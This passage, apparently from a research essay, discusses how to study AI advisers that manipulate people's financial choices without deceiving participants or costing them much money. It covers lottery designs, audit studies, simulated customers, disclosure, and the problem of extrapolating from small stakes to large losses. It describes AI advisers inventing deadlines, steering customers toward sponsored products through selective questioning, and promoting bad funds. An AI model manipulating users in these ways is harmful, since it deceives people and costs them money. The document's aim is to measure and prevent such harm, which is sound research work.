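| 50% | $5 | 200 |
| 80% | $2 | 125 |

A participant who ignores the advice and splits her money evenly keeps $5. At 10%, she does better by following the advice, so if she loses her money by following it, she may have been unlucky rather than manipulated. At 50%, she can't learn anything from a recommendation alone. If she follows it anyway, the adviser's arguments or manner may have swayed her, or she may have followed it because she had to pick something.

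To separate persuasion from reasonable trust, researchers could give a control group the same odds and a one-line recommendation from the same adviser, but no conversation. If people who talk to the misleading adviser lose more than people who only read its recommendation, the conversation caused the extra losses. But every participant would start with some suspicion, so the study couldn't measure how the adviser affects people who have none.

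### Ten tasks, one of them real

Bardsley (2001), in *Control Without Deception*, proposed a way to show people invented information without lying to them. In his conditional information lottery, participants face several situations, knowing that only one is real but not which one. Only their choice in the real situation affects their pay. Bardsley wrote that the design "offers all the benefits of deception without actually deceiving anyone". He used it to repeat an experiment on sharing that had originally used deception, and got similar results. In the survey by Charness and colleagues, 28 economists named the lottery as an alternative to using confederates or bots.

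*Social Interaction Effects in the Laboratory and Society*, by Bardsley and Sausgruber, describes the lottery in more detail. At the University of Amsterdam, 156 people each played 13 rounds of a game in which they could keep ten tokens or put some into a shared fund. In 12 rounds, the other players' contributions were fictional. The researchers explained this beforehand, checked that people understood it, and based the fictional contributions on real ones from an earlier experiment.

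Participants still responded to what they saw. When their own group had given generously, they gave an average of 4.83 tokens if a second group had also been generous and 3.97 if it had not, although the second group did not affect their pay. People can evidently be influenced by behaviour they know is probably invented.

In the adviser study, a participant might have ten conversations, each about a different pair of funds. The researchers tell her that what they say about the adviser is true in one conversation, the real one, and may be false in the other nine. Every screen calls the adviser impartial. This is true in the real conversation, but in the other nine the researchers have told the adviser to promote the bad fund. At the end, she learns which conversation was real and keeps whatever was left of her $10 in it.

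This approach lets researchers be honest with the participant and also protects her money. She can't lose anything to the manipulative adviser, because the nine conversations in which it tries to mislead her don't count.

Participants have less incentive to think carefully about each task when only one in ten is real. A participant's choice affects $10 in the real task and nothing in the others. Bardsley and Sausgruber reason that participants should treat each task as if it alone were real, since their choice makes no difference otherwise. That would be right if thinking took no effort. Suppose checking the adviser's claims would save a participant $4 in the real task, but is tedious enough that she would pay 50 cents to avoid it. In a study with one task, checking is worthwhile. With ten tasks, checking the claims in any one of them saves her only 40 cents on average, so she doesn't do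 it.

| Design | At stake if the task is real | Expected stakes in each task |
|---|---|---|
| One task, $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Ten tasks, one real, $10 | $10 | $1 |
| Ten tasks, one real, $100 | $100 | $10 |

Researchers could restore the incentive by raising the endowment to $100. That costs ten times as much per participant but no more per conversation. Ten conversations also take time, and participants may become tired or wary. In Bardsley and Sausgruber's experiment, contributions tended to fall in later rounds.

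A more serious problem arises when the invented information is about whether an adviser can be trusted. The participant's choice counts only if the adviser really is impartial, so her best strategy is to trust it every time. If she catches it inventing a deadline, she can conclude that the task is fictional and her choice doesn't matter. Noticing a trick might save her money outside the study but not here, so the lottery would probably make an AI look more dangerous than it is.

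Researchers could fix this by sometimes making the manipulative adviser the real one and telling participants that they sometimes do this. Vigilance could then save participants money, but they could again lose money to the adviser, and the researchers would have given them the same kind of warning as in a study with stated odds.

### Buyers who never buy

Audit studies can test financial advice as well as discrimination. Researchers train people to pose as customers and record the advice they receive. The posed customers have no savings at risk because they don't act on the advice, but the advisers are selling real products for real commissions.

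Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013), in *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, sent trained buyers to life insurance agents in India. They compared term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, with whole life insurance, which includes savings and usually earns the agent a larger commission. By their calculation, buying term insurance and putting the difference in a savings account could be worth more than six times as much as a whole life policy. In 60 pilot visits by buyers for whom term insurance was suitable, only 9% of agents recommended it.

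The researchers then randomly varied what buyers needed and which product they said they preferred. Agents responded as much to buyers' mistaken preferences as to their needs, even when the agents would have earned more by correcting the mistake. They gave better advice to buyers who mentioned having seen another agent, and worse advice to those who seemed to know less about insurance.

In *The Market for Financial Advice* (Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar, 2012), trained buyers showed financial advisers in the United States different investment portfolios, some of which reflected common mistakes. The advisers often reinforced these mistakes when doing so was in their own interest, and they recommended funds with higher fees even to buyers who already had a diversified, low-fee portfolio.

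Audits of AI advisers could largely avoid the deception that audits of people involve. Researchers could send trained buyers to a bank's chatbot without misleading a salesperson, and they would test the instructions a company uses instead of ones they wrote.

An audit by trained buyers would show only what the chatbot recommends. A trained buyer follows a script and knows she won't buy anything, so her reaction is poor evidence of whether a real customer would be persuaded. An audit can detect attempts at manipulation, and therefore process harm, but it can't measure how much money people lose.

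Researchers also need a convincing standard for bad advice. A European Commission study based on about 1,200 visits to financial advisers rated almost 60% of the advice unsuitable. Anagol and colleagues criticise it for counting recommendations to buy shares or mutual funds as too risky, although economists generally think a diversified portfolio should include shares. An audit of AI advisers would be easier to interpret if one product on offer were clearly worse than another, as in the Indian study.

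### Simulated customers

If the customer is a computer program, researchers can let an AI manipulate it without deceiving any people or causing them to lose money. They can also set the customer's preferences exactly, which makes a bad choice easy to identify.

In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used this approach to study an AI shopping assistant that influences customers by choosing which question to ask. In one example, two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, but the other is better on a third feature, which matters most to the customer. The assistant asks only whether she cares more about comfort or battery life. She truthfully answers comfort, and a second AI, which doesn't know about the sponsorship, recommends the sponsored pair. She gets the wrong headphones even though nobody has said anything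 false.

Li tested 40 cases with three sets of instructions for the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. The recommender chose the sponsored product in 40% of cases when the assistant had neutral instructions. The rate was the same when the assistant was told that the platform would profit from a sale but that it should remain helpful, and rose to 70% when it was explicitly told not to ask about the rival's main strength. Compared with neutral questioning, the customer got a worse product in 12 of the 40 cases and a better one in none.

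The simulated customer in the main test was a fixed rule that compared two numbers and reported the larger. It could be given the wrong question, but flattery, time pressure and persistence couldn't affect it. Li presents the experiment as a stress test and doesn't claim that it measures effects on real shoppers.

Researchers can simulate a more lifelike customer with a second AI model, but it may not behave as a person would. Li cites Zhou and colleagues (2026) and Seshadri and colleagues (2026) for the view that simulated users are not reliable stand-ins for people. In two studies described earlier, Google DeepMind's AI used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, and the AI models that Shen and colleagues tested could predict only roughly how real people's beliefs would change.

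Simulations seem most useful for choosing what to test. Researchers could try hundreds of sales tactics on simulated customers and then study a few of those tactics with people. They might miss tactics that work only on people, but they would expose fewer participants to manipulation.

### Real conflicts of interest, openly disclosed

Economists have long studied advisers who earn money by giving bad advice to people who know about the conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *No Conflict* describes one such experiment by Sah and Loewenstein. Advisers learned that 409 of the 900 positions in a grid contained dots. Advisees saw only a small part of the grid and earned money for estimating the total accurately, while advisers could earn even more if the estimates were wrong. Researchers can run an experiment like this without lying, because the conflict is real and they can tell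 advisees about it.

Researchers could do something similar by letting another participant write an AI adviser's instructions. They would pay her a commission on every dollar that investors put into the bad fund, and tell investors about the commission. The researchers would lose some control, because she might write honest or ineffective instructions. Investors would also know in advance that someone stood to gain from misleading them.

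Experiments with human advisers suggest that knowing about an adviser's conflict of interest often gives people little protection. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally didn't discount biased advice enough, even when the conflict was disclosed. Disclosure could also make the advice worse. Advisers felt entitled to exaggerate once they had admitted their bias, and had a strategic reason to if they expected people to discount their advice. An AI may not feel entitled to exaggerate, but the person writing its instructions might, and a capable model could exaggerate for the same strategic reason.

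*Disclosure, Trust and Persuasion in Insurance Markets* (de Meza, Irlenbusch and Reyniers, 2010) reports a high-stakes insurance experiment in which telling buyers about the seller's commission and the policy's value for money had virtually no effect, although most buyers said they valued such information. Generally trusting buyers, however, took advice more readily, bought more insurance and felt less pressured.

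Some experiments have found that disclosure works. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that it works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Real bias is usually harder to recognise. If so, telling participants that an adviser "will try to mislead you" could protect them much more than telling them that it "receives a commission", even if both statements are true. A truthful study with a very blunt warning might therefore make an AI look less dangerous than it is.

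### Can an AI manipulate people who expect it?

Even if manipulation has to be hidden influence, researchers can usually warn participants and still study it, because a warning rarely reveals everything. A participant who knows that her adviser may be biased still doesn't know whether it is, which fund it favours or which of its claims are false. Even one who knows that it earns a commission on the bad fund may not notice that it has invented a deadline. If manipulation is trickery or pressure instead, a warning is even less of a problem, since people can fall for a trick they were warned about or give in to nagging they recognise.

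The limited evidence from AI experiments supports the same conclusion. In both the quiz and the e-book experiments, an AI swayed many people despite a warning. An AI can therefore mislead people who have reason to be careful, at least when little money is at stake.

Economists can also reply that warned participants are more like real consumers than unsuspecting ones are. People outside the laboratory know that salespeople earn commissions and that companies build chatbots to make money. *Understanding the Incentives of Commissions Motivated Agents* (2012), an earlier draft of the Indian insurance study, describes an optimistic version of this view, in which consumers understand how commissions affect agents and make the best choices for themselves. If that is right, falsely calling an adviser impartial makes participants trust it more than they normally would, which makes the study less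 realistic.

This reply may well be right that customers know agents earn commissions, but there is little evidence from the Indian market that they choose well as a result. Anagol and colleagues report that about 90% of buyers there used agents, and that more than 80% of the policies sold in 2000 combined insurance with savings. Some buyers may have wanted a policy that forced them to save, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the sales.

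General suspicion also differs from a warning just before a decision. Someone may know that chatbots can be biased but not think of it while discussing her pension with one that has helped her with recipes for a year. The economists' reply is stronger for a shop's sales chatbot, which customers expect to promote its products, than for a general assistant that has never tried to sell them anything.

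Researchers could reduce this difference by first asking people how likely they think a chatbot is to have a hidden commercial interest. If the typical answer were 30%, researchers could run the study with a 30% chance of a misleading adviser and tell participants so. Participants would hear roughly what they already believed, though they would be more likely to keep it in mind.

They could also vary the odds, with a 10% chance of a misleading adviser for some participants, 30% for others and 50% for the rest. If people who met the misleading adviser lost about as much at 10% as at 50%, warnings would seem to matter little, and the adviser would probably affect unwarned people similarly. If losses rose steeply as the odds fell, a truthful study would be a poor guide to what happens to unsuspecting people. Part of any rise would occur because people reasonably trust an adviser who is less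 likely to mislead them, so each group would need its own control group, given the same odds but only a one-line recommendation.

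## What can small stakes show about large losses?

Even in a truthful study with well-chosen odds, participants would be deciding about a few dollars. No participant in the AI manipulation experiments described earlier could lose more than about £10, and most of the experiments put about a dollar at risk. Regulators and AI companies worry about much larger losses.

The EU's AI Act bans manipulative AI only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which describes the abilities that would make a model dangerous enough to need special precautions, sets a higher threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if this could reasonably result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world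 without generative AI. The company calls the threshold exploratory and does not specify how much money or how many victims would make the harm severe. The company assessed a newer model for harmful manipulation in *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

An AI could cause severe total losses by taking a little from many people or a lot from fewer people. Taking $1 from each of 100 million people would cost them $100 million in total, as would taking $50,000 from each of 2,000 people. Experiments with small stakes are fairly direct evidence about many small losses, since talking a participant into buying an e-book is much like talking a customer into buying one. A choice about a dollar is much weaker evidence about whether the same AI could talk someone out of her savings.

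### Errors in both directions

Small stakes may make people look easier to manipulate than they are. If checking the adviser's claims takes ten minutes, a participant with $1 at risk may sensibly not bother, even if she doubts them. With $5,000 at risk, she might read the fund's documents, wait a day before deciding or ask her sister, and her bank might query the transfer. A half-hour online study allows little of this. The money also usually comes from the researchers, so she may be more careless with it than with her own.

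But small stakes also leave out much of what makes fraud work:

- **Greed.** Hardly anyone gets excited about doubling a dollar, but someone who hears that she could double $20,000 may badly want it to be true.
- **Fear.** A caller who threatens a person with arrest can frighten her in a way that an investment adviser in a study she agreed to join cannot.
- **Trust.** A fraudster can spend weeks being kind and attentive before mentioning money, while a participant usually meets the adviser only minutes before she decides.
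- **Sunk costs.** Someone who has put $3,000 into a fake investment may pay a $500 "release fee" because refusing would mean accepting that the $3,000 is gone.

Fraudsters also don't need to persuade typical people. A study measures how often its participants gave in, but a fraudster can contact 10,000 people, drop everyone who hesitates and concentrate on the few who remain.

Whether small stakes overstate or understate the danger probably depends on the kind of loss. They seem more likely to overstate it for a single purchase from a shop's chatbot, mainly because buyers take less care with small sums than with large ones. For an investment fraud that lasts two months, small-stakes experiments may understate the danger because they leave out weeks of manipulation.

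### Do people reason better when more money depends on it?

Economists have argued about stake size for decades, mostly with evidence from tasks in which nobody tries to mislead the participant. In 1986 Richard Thaler summarised a common dismissal of laboratory findings about human error: "If the stakes are large enough, people will get it right." Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed the evidence in 1999 and concluded that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". But according to *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023), earlier experiments on such errors had compared only small payments with even smaller ones or none.

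Enke and colleagues tested much larger sums on 1,236 students in Nairobi, Kenya. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either 130 or 13,000 Kenyan shillings, about $1.30 or $130. The researchers picked one of the last two answers at random and paid the bonus if it was correct. The larger bonus was slightly more than the typical student's monthly income.

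Students took about 40% longer over each question when the larger bonus was available, so they evidently believed in it and tried harder. Their answers hardly improved:

| Task | Correct with $1.30 at stake | Change with $130 at stake, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | +9.9 |
| Judging a probability, abstract version | 11% | −2.7 |
| Judging a probability, intuitive version | 25% | +7.5 |
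| Testing a logical rule, abstract version | 19% | −4.8 |
| Testing a logical rule, intuitive version | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but many people answer 10.

A separate task tested anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards an irrelevant number. Students saw a number based on the last digit of their phone number, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. When the irrelevant number was 10 higher, their estimates were about 5 higher on average, whichever bonus was at stake. Salespeople can use anchoring by mentioning a high price first, and an AI could do the same.

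Enke and colleagues suggest that large bonuses make people rely less on gut feelings but don't give them the skills to solve a harder problem. If that applies to advice, someone with a lot of money at stake might be better at resisting an invented deadline, because she would slow down and notice it made no sense. But she might be no better at spotting a misleading comparison of two funds' fees if she didn't know how to compare fees.

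The result should also make people less confident in their intuitions about high stakes. The researchers asked 68 experimental economists and Harvard students trained in the field to predict it. On average, they expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25% over the small one.

However, the students couldn't ask anyone for help, and leaving a question unanswered would have earned them nothing. People can often protect their savings by doing nothing, which takes no skill. High stakes could therefore prevent many losses without improving anyone's reasoning, if they make people more likely to refuse.

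### Do people become more cautious?

Some evidence suggests that people behave differently when the stakes are large. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries, with payoffs of a few dollars at first and then 20, 50 or 90 times as much. Participants became much more cautious when the large payoffs were real, but not when they were hypothetical, even though the largest hypothetical amounts were several hundred dollars. *High Stakes Behavior with Low Payoffs* takes these results to mean that neither hypothetical choices nor small payments are a good guide to decisions about large payments.

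Researchers probably can't make up for small stakes by increasing an imaginary sum. Participants in the Google DeepMind finance task divided an imaginary $1,000, and they probably wouldn't have been much more careful with an imaginary $100,000.

The experiment's design had a problem, because every participant faced the same set of choices for small payoffs before facing it for large ones. Harrison and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, argued that the earlier choices could have affected the later ones. Holt and Laury accepted the point and ran a new experiment to avoid the problem.

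The same two economists' experiment on losses, described earlier, also avoids this problem because each participant made choices at only one scale. When the real stakes were 15 times as high, people made more safe choices about gains but almost the same number about losses.

This suggests that as the sums grew, an AI would find it harder to persuade people to make a risky investment, but perhaps not to make a payment it presented as a way to avoid a worse loss. The evidence is limited, since only 32 people faced the larger real losses. The students in Barcelona who had received their money months earlier did become more cautious as possible losses grew.

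Laury and Holt think emotion may explain why real money matters, because people probably feel more strongly about gains and losses they will actually experience. In a lottery experiment, fear of losing can only make a person more careful, but a fraudster can use the same fear to rush her, for example by telling her that her savings are in danger and she must move them today.

### Buying high stakes cheaply

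Enke and colleagues chose a low-income country because they could afford very large bonuses there. Students in the high-stakes group earned an average bonus of about $34, or roughly $20,000 in total for 600 people. The researchers compare the $130 bonus each winner received to about $2,350 in the United States, where income per person was 18 times as high. Paying the same number of winners that much would have cost around $370,000.

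Nobody could lose money in this experiment, so it seems a weak objection that the stakes were high only because the participants were poor. Everyone received about $4.50 for taking part, and roughly a quarter of the high-stakes group won more than a month's income for about an hour's work. Harvard's ethics board approved the study, and the laboratory doesn't allow deception. The main unfairness was between students, since half of them could win only a hundredth as much as the rest. The researchers gave everyone in a session the same possible bonus, mainly because the laboratory worried that participants would resent seeing others earn more.

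A manipulation study would be harder to defend. Suppose researchers gave a student in Nairobi a $130 endowment and an AI adviser talked her out of all of it. She would be no poorer than when she arrived, but she would have lost enough to live on for a month. That would be a serious loss for her, even though the researchers could easily fund it.

The Belmont commission's warning about placing the burdens of research on disadvantaged people would also apply to researchers who chose Kenya only to save money. It would apply more strongly if the results mainly helped a company launch a chatbot in Europe, and less if the study examined a kind of fraud common in Kenya. But if researchers avoided poorer countries altogether, people in Kenya might get little protection from studies done elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues note that earlier research on AI persuasion mostly used American and British participants,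 and their own results differed between countries.

It is also uncertain how far the Nairobi results apply to other people. The students got 34% of the puzzle answers right, close to the 36% in a large review of mostly American and European studies. But the students' average age was 22, and a month's income is still much less than a retired person's life savings.

### Why large gains are easier to study

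Enke and colleagues could have made the same final payments by giving every student in the high-stakes group $130 and taking it back after a wrong answer. About three quarters of the group would then have had to return more than a month's income. An ethics board would probably find this much more troubling than withholding a bonus they hadn't earned.

If the $130 were the students' own money, most of them would suffer a real loss, which few ethics boards would accept. Judging by Thaler and Johnson's experience, few students would volunteer on those terms, but a chance to win a month's income attracts almost anyone.

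The best evidence about very high stakes concerns money that people could win. Researchers studying manipulation need evidence about money that people could lose. If Laury and Holt are right that stake size affects caution differently for gains and losses, researchers can't assume that results about gains carry over to losses.

### From $1 to $5,000

Even a study that measured small losses perfectly could leave large ones very uncertain. Suppose 30% of people follow an AI's bad advice when it could cost them $1, and that compliance falls as the stake *s* rises. One simple model is logistic:

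ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.847 − *b* × ln(*s*)

Here *p* is the chance that someone follows the advice, and *b* measures how much the stake matters. The number −0.847 sets compliance at 30% when the stake is $1. Each doubling of the stake lowers the odds of compliance, *p* / (1 − *p*), by about 3% if *b* is 0.05 and by about 19% if *b* is 0.3.

| Stake | Compliance if *b* = 0.05 | Compliance if *b* = 0.3 |
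|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 31% | 35% |
| $1 | 30% | 30% |
| $100 | 25% | 10% |
| $5,000 | 22% | 3% |

The two versions' predictions differ by only four percentage points at 50 cents, but at $5,000 one predicts about seven times as many victims as the other. If an AI gave this advice to a million people, one version predicts that about 219,000 of them would lose $5,000 each, while the other predicts about 32,000 people would.

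The versions would be hard to distinguish in a study limited to small stakes. Suppose researchers compare a group risking 50 cents with a group risking $1. They would need roughly 1,650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even the steeper decline at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 62,000 per group to detect the shallower one.

Larger stakes help much more than larger samples. If the researchers compared $1 with $100 instead, about 60 people per group would be enough to detect the steeper decline. The endowments for the $100 group would cost at most $6,000.

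Researchers would still have to assume that the pattern continues from $100 to $5,000, and it might not. People may have a rule of thumb, such as talking to their family before spending more than $1,000, which would make compliance drop suddenly at an amount the study never tested. The model also leaves out trust and sunk costs, which could make compliance rise with the stake over a long fraud.

Researchers also need to separate the AI's effect from the bad choices people would make without it. As the stakes rise, the AI can become much less persuasive but cause much larger losses. Suppose 20% of a control group makes the bad choice at $1, and this share also declines with the stake at the steeper rate. At $5,000, 1.9% of the control group would make the bad choice, compared with 3.2% of people who talked to the AI. The AI's effect would shrink from ten percentage points to just over one,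 but the average extra loss per person would grow from 10 cents to about $66.

### What could fill the gap?

Fraud records cover losses that no experiment could impose. A police report or a bank's file on a customer's claim may show how much someone paid, in how many instalments and over how many weeks, so researchers can study how trust and sunk costs slowly build up.

But these records cover only people who noticed the fraud and reported it. They rarely show how many people the fraudster approached, which we would need to calculate a rate of compliance. Five hundred reported losses might come from 10,000 attempts, a success rate of 5%, or from a million attempts, a rate of 0.05%. Victims also may not know whether they were talking to an AI. Even if they do, a human fraudster might have taken the money anyway, and Google DeepMind's threshold concerns only the harm that generative AI adds.

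Surveys can reach victims who never complained and people who refused to pay. But respondents must remember what happened, recognise it as fraud and be willing to admit it. Large losses are also rare, so studying them requires very large samples. If one adult in 1,000 lost more than $5,000 to an AI-run fraud each year, a survey of 10,000 adults would include about ten of them.

An AI company's logs record exactly what the AI wrote, which victims tend to forget. But the logs cover only the company's own services, so they would not include a fraudster who ran a downloaded model on his own computer. They also usually end before any money moves. Researchers could connect them to bank records, but they would need access to people's private conversations and finances, and the company would have a say in who got it. Google DeepMind's framework already provides for learning from incidents after a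 model's release. Google DeepMind also expects manipulation to cause harm more slowly than some other dangers, so late evidence would be more useful for manipulation than for a cyberattack.

None of these records includes a randomly chosen control group, but researchers could create one without manipulating anyone. A bank could show a new warning about AI-run investment fraud to a random half of its customers and compare the two halves' losses a year later. The difference would measure the losses the warning prevented, not the total losses from AI fraud. But the losses would come from people's own savings, and the study would not have caused them. The bank would probably need a great many customers, because large losses are rare, and it would have to decide when the evidence was good enough to warn everyone.

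Researchers can also raise the stakes in steps, as far as an ethics board allows. They might give separate groups endowments of $1, $10 and $100, starting with a few people at each level and stopping if participants become distressed. Using separate groups avoids the problem Harrison and colleagues identified, because nobody would make a $100 choice after a $1 choice.

Fraudsters often build trust through small transactions before seeking a larger sum. One may ask for $10, pay back $15 and then ask for $100. Researchers could imitate this by letting some participants make successful $1 and $10 investments with an AI adviser before it recommends a bad $100 one, while others receive only the $100 recommendation. Both groups would need to have the same amount of money before the final choice, so that the first group's winnings didn't explain any difference. If people with the longer history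 lost more, the researchers would have measured some of the effect of building trust, and no participant would have lost more than $100 of endowment money.
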